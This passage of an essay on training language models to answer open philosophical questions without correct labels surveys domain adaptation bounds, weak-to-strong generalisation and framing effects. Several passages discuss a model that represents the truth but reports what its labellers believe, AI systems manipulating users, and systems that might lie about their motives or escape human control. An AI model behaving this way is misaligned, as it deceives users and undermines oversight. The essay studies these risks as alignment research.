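The truthful model and the human simulator also affect the bound through d̂. Suppose H contains both, and they agree on all source questions but disagree on 60% of target questions. Then half of the divergence is at least 0.60, apart from sampling error, so the bound can't guarantee fewer than 60% wrong answers on target questions. The developer could reduce the divergence by restricting H to exclude at least one of them. But if the restriction removed the truthful model, λ might rise, and the developer couldn't detect the change without target labels.

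The bound is too loose to predict a large language model's error rate. Even for a simple class (v = 10), with δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled questions of each kind and 0.07 with a million. Large networks are much more flexible, which makes the term larger. A high bound also does not show that a model will do badly, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

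A better bound wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves negative results for every learning algorithm that has no labelled target examples. One common assumption is that a question has the same correct answer in the source set as in the target set. This is easy to accept in philosophy, where the truth of utilitarianism doesn't depend on which dataset asks about it. The theorems show that this assumption doesn't guarantee success, even if we also assume either that the source and target questions are similar or that a single rule does well on both.

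### When answers have many steps

An answer to a philosophical question is usually an argument with many steps, each depending on the ones before, so mistakes can compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of εL² mistakes for an error rate of ε over L steps, and attributes it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 50² × 0.01 = 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if mistakes did not compound.

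The actual number of mistakes would usually be lower than 25. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, then step t is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 10.9 mistakes over 50 steps. Ross and colleagues also give an exact formula for a sequence-prediction example. It fits a chain of yes-or-no steps in which one mistake reverses all later answers until another mistake reverses them back, and it gives about 9.4 mistakes with the same numbers. In both cases, a 1% chance of a new mistake at each step can make about a fifth of a 50-step argument wrong.

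Ross and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert corrects the learner as it acts. After each round, the developer adds the expert's corrections to the training set and retrains the learner on the whole set. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little further error, the bound on total error grows in proportion to L instead of L².

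DAgger suits tasks in which an expert can handle unfamiliar situations. Ross and colleagues used it to train a program to steer in a racing game, with a person supplying the correct actions. A good driver knows which way to turn even after the program has skidded off the usual line. But a model might write forty steps of an original argument about Newcomb's problem and reach a claim that nobody has considered. A philosopher could write the next step herself, which would help the model imitate her. But she may have no reliable way to tell whether that step is correct, in which case DAgger can't supply the labels the developer needs.

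Compounding error may also be less of an obstacle than the original bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that error need not grow quadratically with sequence length in behaviour cloning, which is imitation by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step, whereas they analyse whole sequences. They show that, under certain conditions, training with the logarithmic loss limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. With enough demonstrations this chance is small, however long the sequence. If it is 1% for a 50-step answer, the expected number of wrong steps is at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, even if a single departure ruins all 50.

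This result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and shares parameters across steps, and if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Language models do share parameters across steps, and they train on the logarithmic loss. But writers vary in how they continue an argument. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless a further condition holds, roughly that mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Performance on simple language generation was also largely independent of length, though they describe those results as "more nuanced".

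Even under ideal conditions, the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the expert, and Foster and colleagues do not assume the expert is optimal. A model could avoid compounding error entirely and still copy the expert's mistakes.

### Does pretraining favour the truth?

A good objection to all of this is that a pretrained model doesn't start out neutral between truth and human opinion. It has learned from laboratory reports, computer logs and medical records as well as opinions, and representing how the world works helps it predict those records. Fine-tuning might then mainly teach it to report what it already represents. Christiano and colleagues find such honest generalisation "prima facie plausible", because directly translating an existing understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

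But pretraining also teaches a model a great deal about people. Predicting a forum post about vaccines requires some idea of what its writer believes, and predicting a textbook requires some idea of what experts believe. A pretrained model may therefore be able to simulate its labellers just as easily. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the true answers to its questions appear in human writing and a model could do well by imitating better-informed writers.

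A more informative experiment would use questions on which the truth and the labellers' answers differ in a predictable way. For example, researchers could use a chess program that looks only three moves ahead to judge which side is winning, and use its answers in place of human labels. A much stronger program would supply the ground truth. They would fine-tune a model only on positions where the two programs agree, then test it where they disagree. Agreement with the stronger program would be evidence of a bias towards truth, and agreement with the weaker one evidence of labeller simulation. Comparing a pretrained model with an otherwise identical one trained from scratch would show how much pretraining contributed.

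The researchers could then add positions that the weaker program labels wrongly and count how many are needed to change the model's behaviour. If 20 in 1,000 were enough, a bias towards truth would offer little protection, since ordinary datasets may easily contain that many shared mistakes. If the model kept agreeing with the stronger program despite hundreds of such labels, the objection would be much more persuasive. Measurements of transfer from easy to hard questions are also relevant, provided the hard questions include some that the labellers would get wrong.

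If the model agreed with the weaker program, researchers would still need to find out whether the model represented the right verdict at all. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses simple classifiers called probes to search a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for patterns that point to the truth even when its output is false. A successful probe would show that the information is there, but not that fine-tuning on answers would lead the model to report it. A probe trained on easy questions also faces a version of the original problem, because it might detect what people believe instead of what is true.

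Both methods work only where the researchers know the right answers. If a model showed a bias towards truth in chess, it would be more likely to answer honestly on other subjects too, especially if researchers found the same bias in medicine and physics. To extend the conclusion to utilitarianism, they would have to assume that the model learned something about moral truth, as well as moral opinion, in pretraining, and they couldn't test that assumption in the same way.

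## How open philosophical questions differ from other questions without labels

In the vault example, anyone who opened the door could find out whether the diamond is still there, but nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is true by looking. Philosophers also disagree about what would make an answer correct and which methods would find it. This makes it harder to say what a model should learn from people's answers and to tell whether the model has learned it.

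### Extending a concept to an unfamiliar case

Much of philosophy consists of working out how familiar concepts apply to unusual cases. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), gives knowledge as an example. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test this on a difficult case. If you look at a stopped clock that shows three o'clock when it happens to be three, your belief about the time is justified and true, but most people would deny that you know the time. The philosopher must then either revise the definition or reject that judgement.

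Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. They give some weight to a judgement about a case, but may abandon it if it conflicts with a simple, appealing principle. Someone who has always eaten meat may decide that her principles about suffering rule it out. Another person with the same principles and habits may weaken the principles and keep eating meat, so two careful people can use this method and reach different conclusions.

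Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, compares this process to answering out-of-distribution questions, with our existing judgements as the labelled examples. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even people who share the same values may disagree about this. Two people who both oppose needless suffering could differ on how much a pig's suffering counts and on whether that suffering is needless if the experiment might save a child.

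Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to pigs. We might still want a model to extend them as we would, even though nobody can describe precisely how that is. He therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than simply correct philosophy. He leaves open which humans the model should resemble.

### What a missing label could mean

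If moral questions have objective answers, the question about pigs has a ground truth, just as the Riemann hypothesis does, and a label could be wrong even if everyone agreed with it. A model's answer that differed from human opinion might be right, but the developer would have no independent way to confirm it.

Suppose instead that moral truth depends on human attitudes, for example on what people would value after long and careful reflection. Labels would then be better evidence, because the ground truth would be a fact about people. They could still be wrong, since nobody has finished reflecting, and a human simulator would copy what the labellers say now. People might also reach different conclusions after reflection, so the correct answer about pigs could differ from one person to another, and a single label would be wrong for some of them.

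Some questions may have no answer. It may be neither true nor false that a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because our use of the word "alive" doesn't settle the matter. A good reply would explain this, but if every label is "yes" or "no", training pushes the model to choose one. The model may then sound confident even though the answer depends on how we decide to use a word. Carlsmith suspects that such cases also arise outside ethics, when a change in scientific theory leaves it unclear whether an old concept still applies.

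A developer can't first find out which of these situations applies to ethics, because whether moral truth is objective is itself a conceptual question. The safest labels would make sense in all three situations. An example is a judgement that a particular objection to utilitarianism rests on a misreading.

### When asking people influences their answer

Even if the right answer depends on what people would accept, a model may not be able to find it by asking them. Carlsmith uses manipulation as an example. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. An AI system that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser would constantly face cases that nobody has considered.

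Such a system might try to ask a user whether some way of influencing her would be manipulative, but the case might be too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. Even in a simple case, the system might predict that she would approve of the plan under one description and object to it under another. Its choice of description would then determine her answer, and choosing properly would require knowing what counts as manipulation.

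The wording and order of questions influence the judgments of experts in philosophy as well as those of other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one person's death.

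In the Switch version, the person flips a switch to divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills someone. Participants also saw either Push, in which the person pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which the person pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as the neutral point. These are the average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers together:

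| Action | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, participants rated flipping the switch as slightly good if they saw it first and slightly bad if they had just read about pushing or dropping someone. They were also more likely to give flipping the switch and pushing someone the same moral rating when the push came first (45%) than when the switch did (24%). The researchers found no evidence that philosophers were less affected by order than other participants.

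The participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so both programmes save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, but the outcomes were the same.

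Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the first description they saw was about lives saved, and 79% did when it was about deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection would help. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, but order and framing affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. Among the 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley actions as equivalent when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This change was larger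 than among other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One objection is that the different choices about the disease were reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive, and "600 people will die" could mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the order of the scenarios would not affect how people respond to each wording, but answers to the second scenario moved towards those for the opposite wording. They accept that the answers might still be rational for some other reason.

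The evidence about general principles is weaker. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers' support for the doctrine was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so this result did not replicate. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the main finding about judgements of cases.

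Participants thought pushing the hiker was worse than flipping the switch whichever case came first, so these experiments don't show that philosophers' judgements are worthless. But if a developer collected labels for the Switch case, the labels would depend partly on the preceding question, and training would teach the model to copy that dependence. Averaging over both orders gives about 3.7, but there is no more reason to treat 3.7 as the moral truth than 3.2 or 4.2. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, because if the order of cases changes the judgements a philosopher starts with, it could also change the principles she ends up with.

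### Copying a method that nobody fully understands

A developer might therefore prefer the model to learn how philosophers reason, including how they notice and correct bad judgements. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), an essay on what philosophy is and how it makes progress, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that we could not tell whether the model had learned this. We understand mathematical proof well enough to write programs that check it, but we have no comparable account of good philosophical reasoning.

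Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can keep revising its answer forever. The computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, but an observer can never be sure that the current answer is final. A model trained on everything the computer had printed so far might match all of it and still settle on a different answer later. To rule this out, we would need to understand how the computer works, and we don't understand philosophical reasoning that well.

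In Dai's simple model, philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and change how they do both in response to what they have learned. For example, a philosopher who encounters Newcomb's problem might start asking how every theory of choice handles accurate predictors. Her later papers would contain the resulting arguments but might not record the change in her habits that led to them.

A model could perhaps learn from human ratings how to evaluate arguments, and a developer could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this might work but sees no reason to be confident that it would. He expects models to have trouble learning how philosophers propose new ideas, because there are few examples. He also expects them to have trouble learning how philosophers' habits change, because nobody can observe those changes.

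The shortage of examples may be less serious than it seemed in 2019. To reason well, a model doesn't have to reproduce how any particular philosopher's views changed. It might develop good habits of its own, but the developer would still need a way to tell whether they were good.

One reader of Dai's essay suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning. Researchers would test them against human reasoning left out of training, and would become more confident if the models kept agreeing with one another as they improved. Dai replied that all of the models might fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. For example, researchers using a test set from before 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, would have learned little about how a model handles accurate predictors. The proposal relies on the same-distribution assumption, because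 the test examples come from problems people have already considered.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators at the time often drew with four or six fingers. Clear pictures of hands were a small part of the training data, just as good philosophy is a small part of the text that language models learn from. But anyone can see that a hand has the wrong number of fingers, and developers can take more photographs or use their knowledge of anatomy. Good philosophy takes much longer to produce than photographs, nobody can state all the principles behind it, and progress is hard to recognise.

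A commenter on the same essay points out that philosophers can't even agree on which examples are good. Someone trained in the tradition of Jacques Derrida and someone trained in analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, might each deny that the other's best work is philosophy. A developer selecting training examples would have to favour one tradition or find a way to compare them. Dai replied that he hoped a better understanding of metaphilosophy would help, but that without it developers would probably rely on their own taste.

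Carlsmith still recommends collecting excellent human examples. He would especially like examples of people extending a concept to a case they actually face, which he thinks may be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. For instance, a record of a doctor deciding how much to tell a frightened patient might teach a model more about manipulation than a proposed definition would, though developers would still have to judge whether the doctor decided well.

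### Capability, disposition and the comparison with forecasting

Carlsmith distinguishes a system's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, because a system that is better than people at every intellectual task can also work out how people would extend the concept of manipulation to a new case. He adds that special training may still be worthwhile, because people may need this capability before such systems exist.

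He worries more about disposition. A system might represent what people would endorse on reflection and still give a different answer, just as a model might represent what happened to the diamond and output what the observers believe.

Many forecasts also lack labels when developers need them. Nobody in 2026 can check a prediction about 2036, but researchers can check the same forecaster's predictions about next month, or test a forecasting method on past events. A good record is evidence that the method works, though long-range forecasts may be harder. Carlsmith observes that ethics never provides this kind of feedback. Researchers can track which moral views become more widely accepted, but acceptance doesn't show that a view is correct.

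Carlsmith considers another possible difference. Alien species with very different minds might develop similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, because bad methods would lead to bad predictions, but different ways of extending moral concepts. If so, training on science and forecasting could give a model good habits for prediction without giving it a human way of doing ethics. Carlsmith is unsure how much harder this would make training, partly because he doesn't know how specific our moral reasoning is to humans.

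### What people know without being able to check it

People already know many things they can't verify. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved beyond the observable universe. We can't check that they still exist, but it would be strange to think they disappeared when we lost sight of them. We also can't prove by observation that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, with fossils and memories of a past that never happened.

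Bentham's Bulldog argues that some philosophical claims are also known, including that average utilitarianism is false. According to this theory, the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, so adding a happy person to the world makes things worse if everyone else is slightly happier than that person. Our ancestors evolved intelligence and certain intuitions because these helped them reproduce, and the ability to assess such theories followed, although evolution didn't select for it. Developers can train for philosophical ability more directly, so Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems could plausibly acquire it too.

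This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model can't learn the answer to a question unless someone can check it. It is less helpful for deciding when to trust the model. The most convincing examples are claims that nearly everyone accepts, and a developer could label those anyway. If a model gave sensible answers about distant stars and then recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, its answers about stars would be only weak evidence that its recommendation was right, because people who accept the same claims about stars disagree about how many boxes to take.

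Another possible explanation for our moral knowledge is that moral truths depend on our own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this can't explain all philosophical knowledge, because whether God exists, for example, doesn't depend on what we think. The post also argues that if moral truth does depend on our attitudes, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because they could verify what people would value under ideal conditions. This second argument seems too optimistic, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions, and the experiments on framing suggest that what people would value could depend on how the cases are presented to them.

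Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges several ways the argument could fail. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent, so a system that started with bad intuitions would remain wrong. A system without consciousness might also be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that systems that fall short would probably still be closer to those answers than humans are.

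Mathematics or science may instead resolve some philosophical confusions. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can't finish a race, because she must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. Mathematicians later defined the sum of an infinite series, and under their definition 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, so infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one. Some philosophers think a puzzle remains.

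A model might also solve some philosophical problems without reasoning about them explicitly. To predict text and pictures involving trees, it needs a workable way to represent what counts as a tree. It can learn this from data even if neither the model nor its developers have a theory of concepts. If solutions to other philosophical problems are similarly useful for prediction, models may find them as they get better at predicting.

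But mathematics and science can settle only part of a question about what people should do, as with laser eye surgery. Biologists could learn a great deal about what pigs feel, but that wouldn't establish how to weigh a pig's suffering against a child's life.

### How much has to be right, and how soon

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. He thinks something could easily go wrong with every way he knows of to get them. People could solve the problems before building powerful AI, or learn enough about philosophical reasoning to program it into AI. They could have AI systems learn it from humans, or pause technological progress while humans spend thousands of years thinking. They could also build AI systems that follow their users' wishes and hope that enough users care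 about philosophy.

One commenter was more optimistic about the last option, because careful users could ask AI systems for help with the philosophical problems. Dai replied that the systems' questions might corrupt the users' values. He also argued that understanding how philosophical reasoning works is itself a philosophical problem, so AI systems would probably help little with it unless people had already made considerable progress.

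Carlsmith agrees that these questions matter but doesn't think people need to answer them before building advanced AI. We often get some philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a particular remark was dishonest, and we can usually recover. The worst things an AI system might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as wrong without much philosophy. When a safe system is unsure about a harder case, it can often ask. Carlsmith would therefore start with systems that follow instructions and don't seek to escape human control, then use them to help with the philosophical problems that can wait.

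He makes an exception for manipulation. People will probably have to rely on systems that can manipulate them while they are still working out what counts as manipulation, so they can't leave that question until later.

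## How far training on easier questions or weaker labels carries over

A developer who lacks correct labels for hard questions can still use supervised fine-tuning and rely on the model to generalise. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the developer trains a model only on questions that people can label correctly, hoping that it will also improve on harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels the hard questions with many mistakes, and the developer hopes that a stronger model trained on these labels, called the student, will outperform the supervisor. The labels alone don't determine how a model will answer other questions, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

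### From school science to college physics

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones, using four sets of questions with known answers. They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. A question that was hard by one measure was often not hard by another, but models generally did worse on harder questions under each measure.

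Most of the experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023. The researchers either put eight to ten solved examples in its prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or trained it on 160 examples. They then compared its accuracy on hard questions after no examples, easy examples and hard examples:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}}$$

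For instance, if the model answers 40% of college questions correctly with no examples, 48% with high-school examples and 50% with college examples, the easy examples recover 8/10 = 80% of the gap. These are the actual results with examples in the prompt:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
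| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General-knowledge trivia | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

All four estimates are above 70%, but only the first is precise. For trivia, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so this test can't rule out that easy examples gave no benefit. Examples also became less useful as they got easier relative to the test questions. On college science and mathematics, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

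Easy examples can be better for training than hard ones if people make more mistakes when labelling hard questions. In one experiment, training on high-school examples produced higher accuracy on college questions than training on college examples once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong.

Since ten high-school problems can't teach a model college physics, Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge that the model gained in pretraining. To check whether the examples only demonstrated the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format, and found that accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples. But they couldn't check whether the test questions had appeared in the pretraining data, so the model may have remembered some of the answers.

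Labels on easy problems can also train a model to judge solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy tasks and used it on harder ones, either to choose among several solutions or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, so the harder tasks needed no human labels. The approach is promising in mathematics, where following a proof is often easier than finding one. However, if the evaluator overrates a certain kind of bad solution, reinforcement learning will train the model to produce more solutions of that kind.

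### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they studied this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable system. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new questions.
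2. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the highest accuracy the student could be expected to reach.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy from the third step. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

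In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a supervisor with 1 billion parameters averaged 43.1% accuracy on five sets of science and common-sense questions. A student with 13 billion parameters averaged 74.7% after training on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. With the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline, the performance gap recovered is (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1) = 83%, but this figure depends on the choice of baseline.

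But the student already averaged 73.8% before any of this training. The weak labels added only 0.9 points, 12% of the 7.4 points that correct labels added. The 83% therefore mostly measures how much better the student already was than its supervisor. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained model.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Their results varied greatly by task:

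| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | Effect of the most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Using models of intermediate size as supervisors in turn helped, especially for larger students |
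| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the replies, without the ratings, added about 10–20 points |

The weak result on chatbot replies matters because RLHF depends on a reward model that makes these predictions. This task is also the most like grading philosophical answers, since it involves comparing two pieces of free-form writing. If a supervisor judges 60% of the pairs correctly and the ceiling is 75%, a student that recovers a tenth of the gap reaches only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues leave open why this task was so much harder than the language questions. In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without that training.

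The confidence term rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. In a simple version, the student's most probable answer serves as a second label. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor's label is "no". Ordinary training would push the probability of "yes" towards zero. If the second label has 60% of the weight, the loss becomes −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the student still answers "yes".

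That helps only if the student's own answers are more accurate than the labels they override. The term slightly reduced performance for smaller students, and on some sets of questions it had little effect or reduced performance.

### When a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited training data, a student that minimises the ordinary loss would copy its supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. The improvements that Burns and colleagues observed therefore depend on the student copying imperfectly. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On language questions, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment.

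Students did copy many of their supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the test questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct answer, it must also share the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of all the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues consistently found high agreement, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence term reduced this agreement, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes.

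Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when the supervisors are human. Pretraining involves much more prediction of what people write than of a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future models may imitate human mistakes much more easily, and that the results from these experiments may be too optimistic.

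*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly which mistakes carry over in a simpler setting, where the student is a linear model and the loss is the squared error. In the main case, the student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Its total error is this inherited part plus the error it would have had with correct labels.

For example, suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's error with correct labels would be 2. If the student filters out 4 of the supervisor's 5, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, and it outperforms the supervisor. If it filters out only 1, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, and it does worse than the supervisor. A developer therefore can't tell from a supervisor's accuracy how useful its labels will be. Li and Cai describe a case with these same totals.

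A student that could represent every error in its labels would filter out none of them. This is worrying for philosophical labels, because language models can probably represent common biases in human judgement, such as the effect of question order on answers to trolley cases.

### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined when students begin to outperform their supervisors. They trained saved copies of two open models from throughout pretraining (154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B) on labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful.

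Students taken from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, failed to outperform their supervisors. Later checkpoints did outperform them, and then the improvement levelled off. Students also tended to do better when a simple classifier could pick out the preferred reply from their activations before they saw any weak labels. In a separate simulation, prolonged training moved a successful student back towards its supervisor's errors.

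Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically for small two-layer networks. They assume that pretraining has narrowed down where a relevant feature lies without identifying it. The student can then find the feature from weak labels, using fewer examples than it would need without that knowledge. How close the student is guaranteed to get to the feature depends partly on the supervisor's error.

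These results support the idea that weak labels draw out what a model has already learned. The chess puzzle results also fit this idea, because GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. But it is unclear whether pretraining teaches a model anything about utilitarianism beyond what people have said about it.

### Learning which labels to trust

A developer could also try to remove the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use questions with known answers to train a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The trust function then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

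Filtering raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on the science and common-sense questions from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. In eight comparisons with different students, training on filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

Filtering mattered less for competition mathematics. One supervisor solved about 4% of the test problems, yet training on its labels raised a student's accuracy from 18.9% to 26.0% without a trust function and to 26.6% with one. Training on correct labels raised the same student's accuracy to 27.4%.

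On chess puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student to supervise a larger one. The last student, a 14-billion-parameter model, solved 48.2% of the puzzles. It solved 44.1% when trained directly on the smallest model's filtered labels, and about 40% when trained on the same number of labels from the official answer key.

Part of the explanation is that the answer key didn't always give the best move. The trust function sometimes kept moves that the key marked as wrong, and Stockfish often rated them above the key's moves. When the researchers replaced these moves with the key's answers, the 14-billion-parameter student's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The choice of puzzles accounted for more of the improvement than these moves did.

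Trust functions still require some correct labels, and they transfer less well when the new task has a different format, such as chess puzzles instead of multiple-choice questions. A developer could train one on multiple-choice science questions and apply it to multiple-choice philosophy questions, such as one about Newcomb's problem. A high score would mean that the supervisor's activations resembled those behind its correct answers in science. To treat the score as evidence about Newcomb's problem, the developer would have to assume that the same pattern indicates a correct answer there.

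### Answers that are expensive and answers that nobody has

In all of these experiments with language models, the researchers had the correct answers, withheld them from the student and used them to measure its accuracy. A developer is in much the same position when correct labels are expensive but obtainable, such as labels for whether a chemical causes cancer. The developer can train on easier cases or weaker labels and spend the money on correct labels for a small test set. If the model gets 80% of 100 test questions right, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure. The developer could also use the test set to decide when to stop training.

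For questions with no accepted answer, the developer can't carry out this test. Li and Cai give an example that shows why more unlabelled questions wouldn't replace it. Each question consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns to answer 2u + z. The correct answer is either ½u + v or its exact opposite, −½u − v. Because the flips are independent, we can find each average squared error by subtracting the correct answer and adding up the squares of the remaining coefficients:

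| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in the first case and better in the second. But the questions, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both, so the developer can't tell from them whether training helped, however many there are. A single correct label would distinguish the two cases. Language models are not linear students, but the example shows that we can't tell from a disagreement between a student and its supervisor which of them is closer to the truth.

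The confidence term raises the same problem. On language questions, researchers could confirm that the students' confident disagreements with the weaker labels were mostly improvements. But if a student leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the term would strengthen that leaning whether or not two-boxing is rational.

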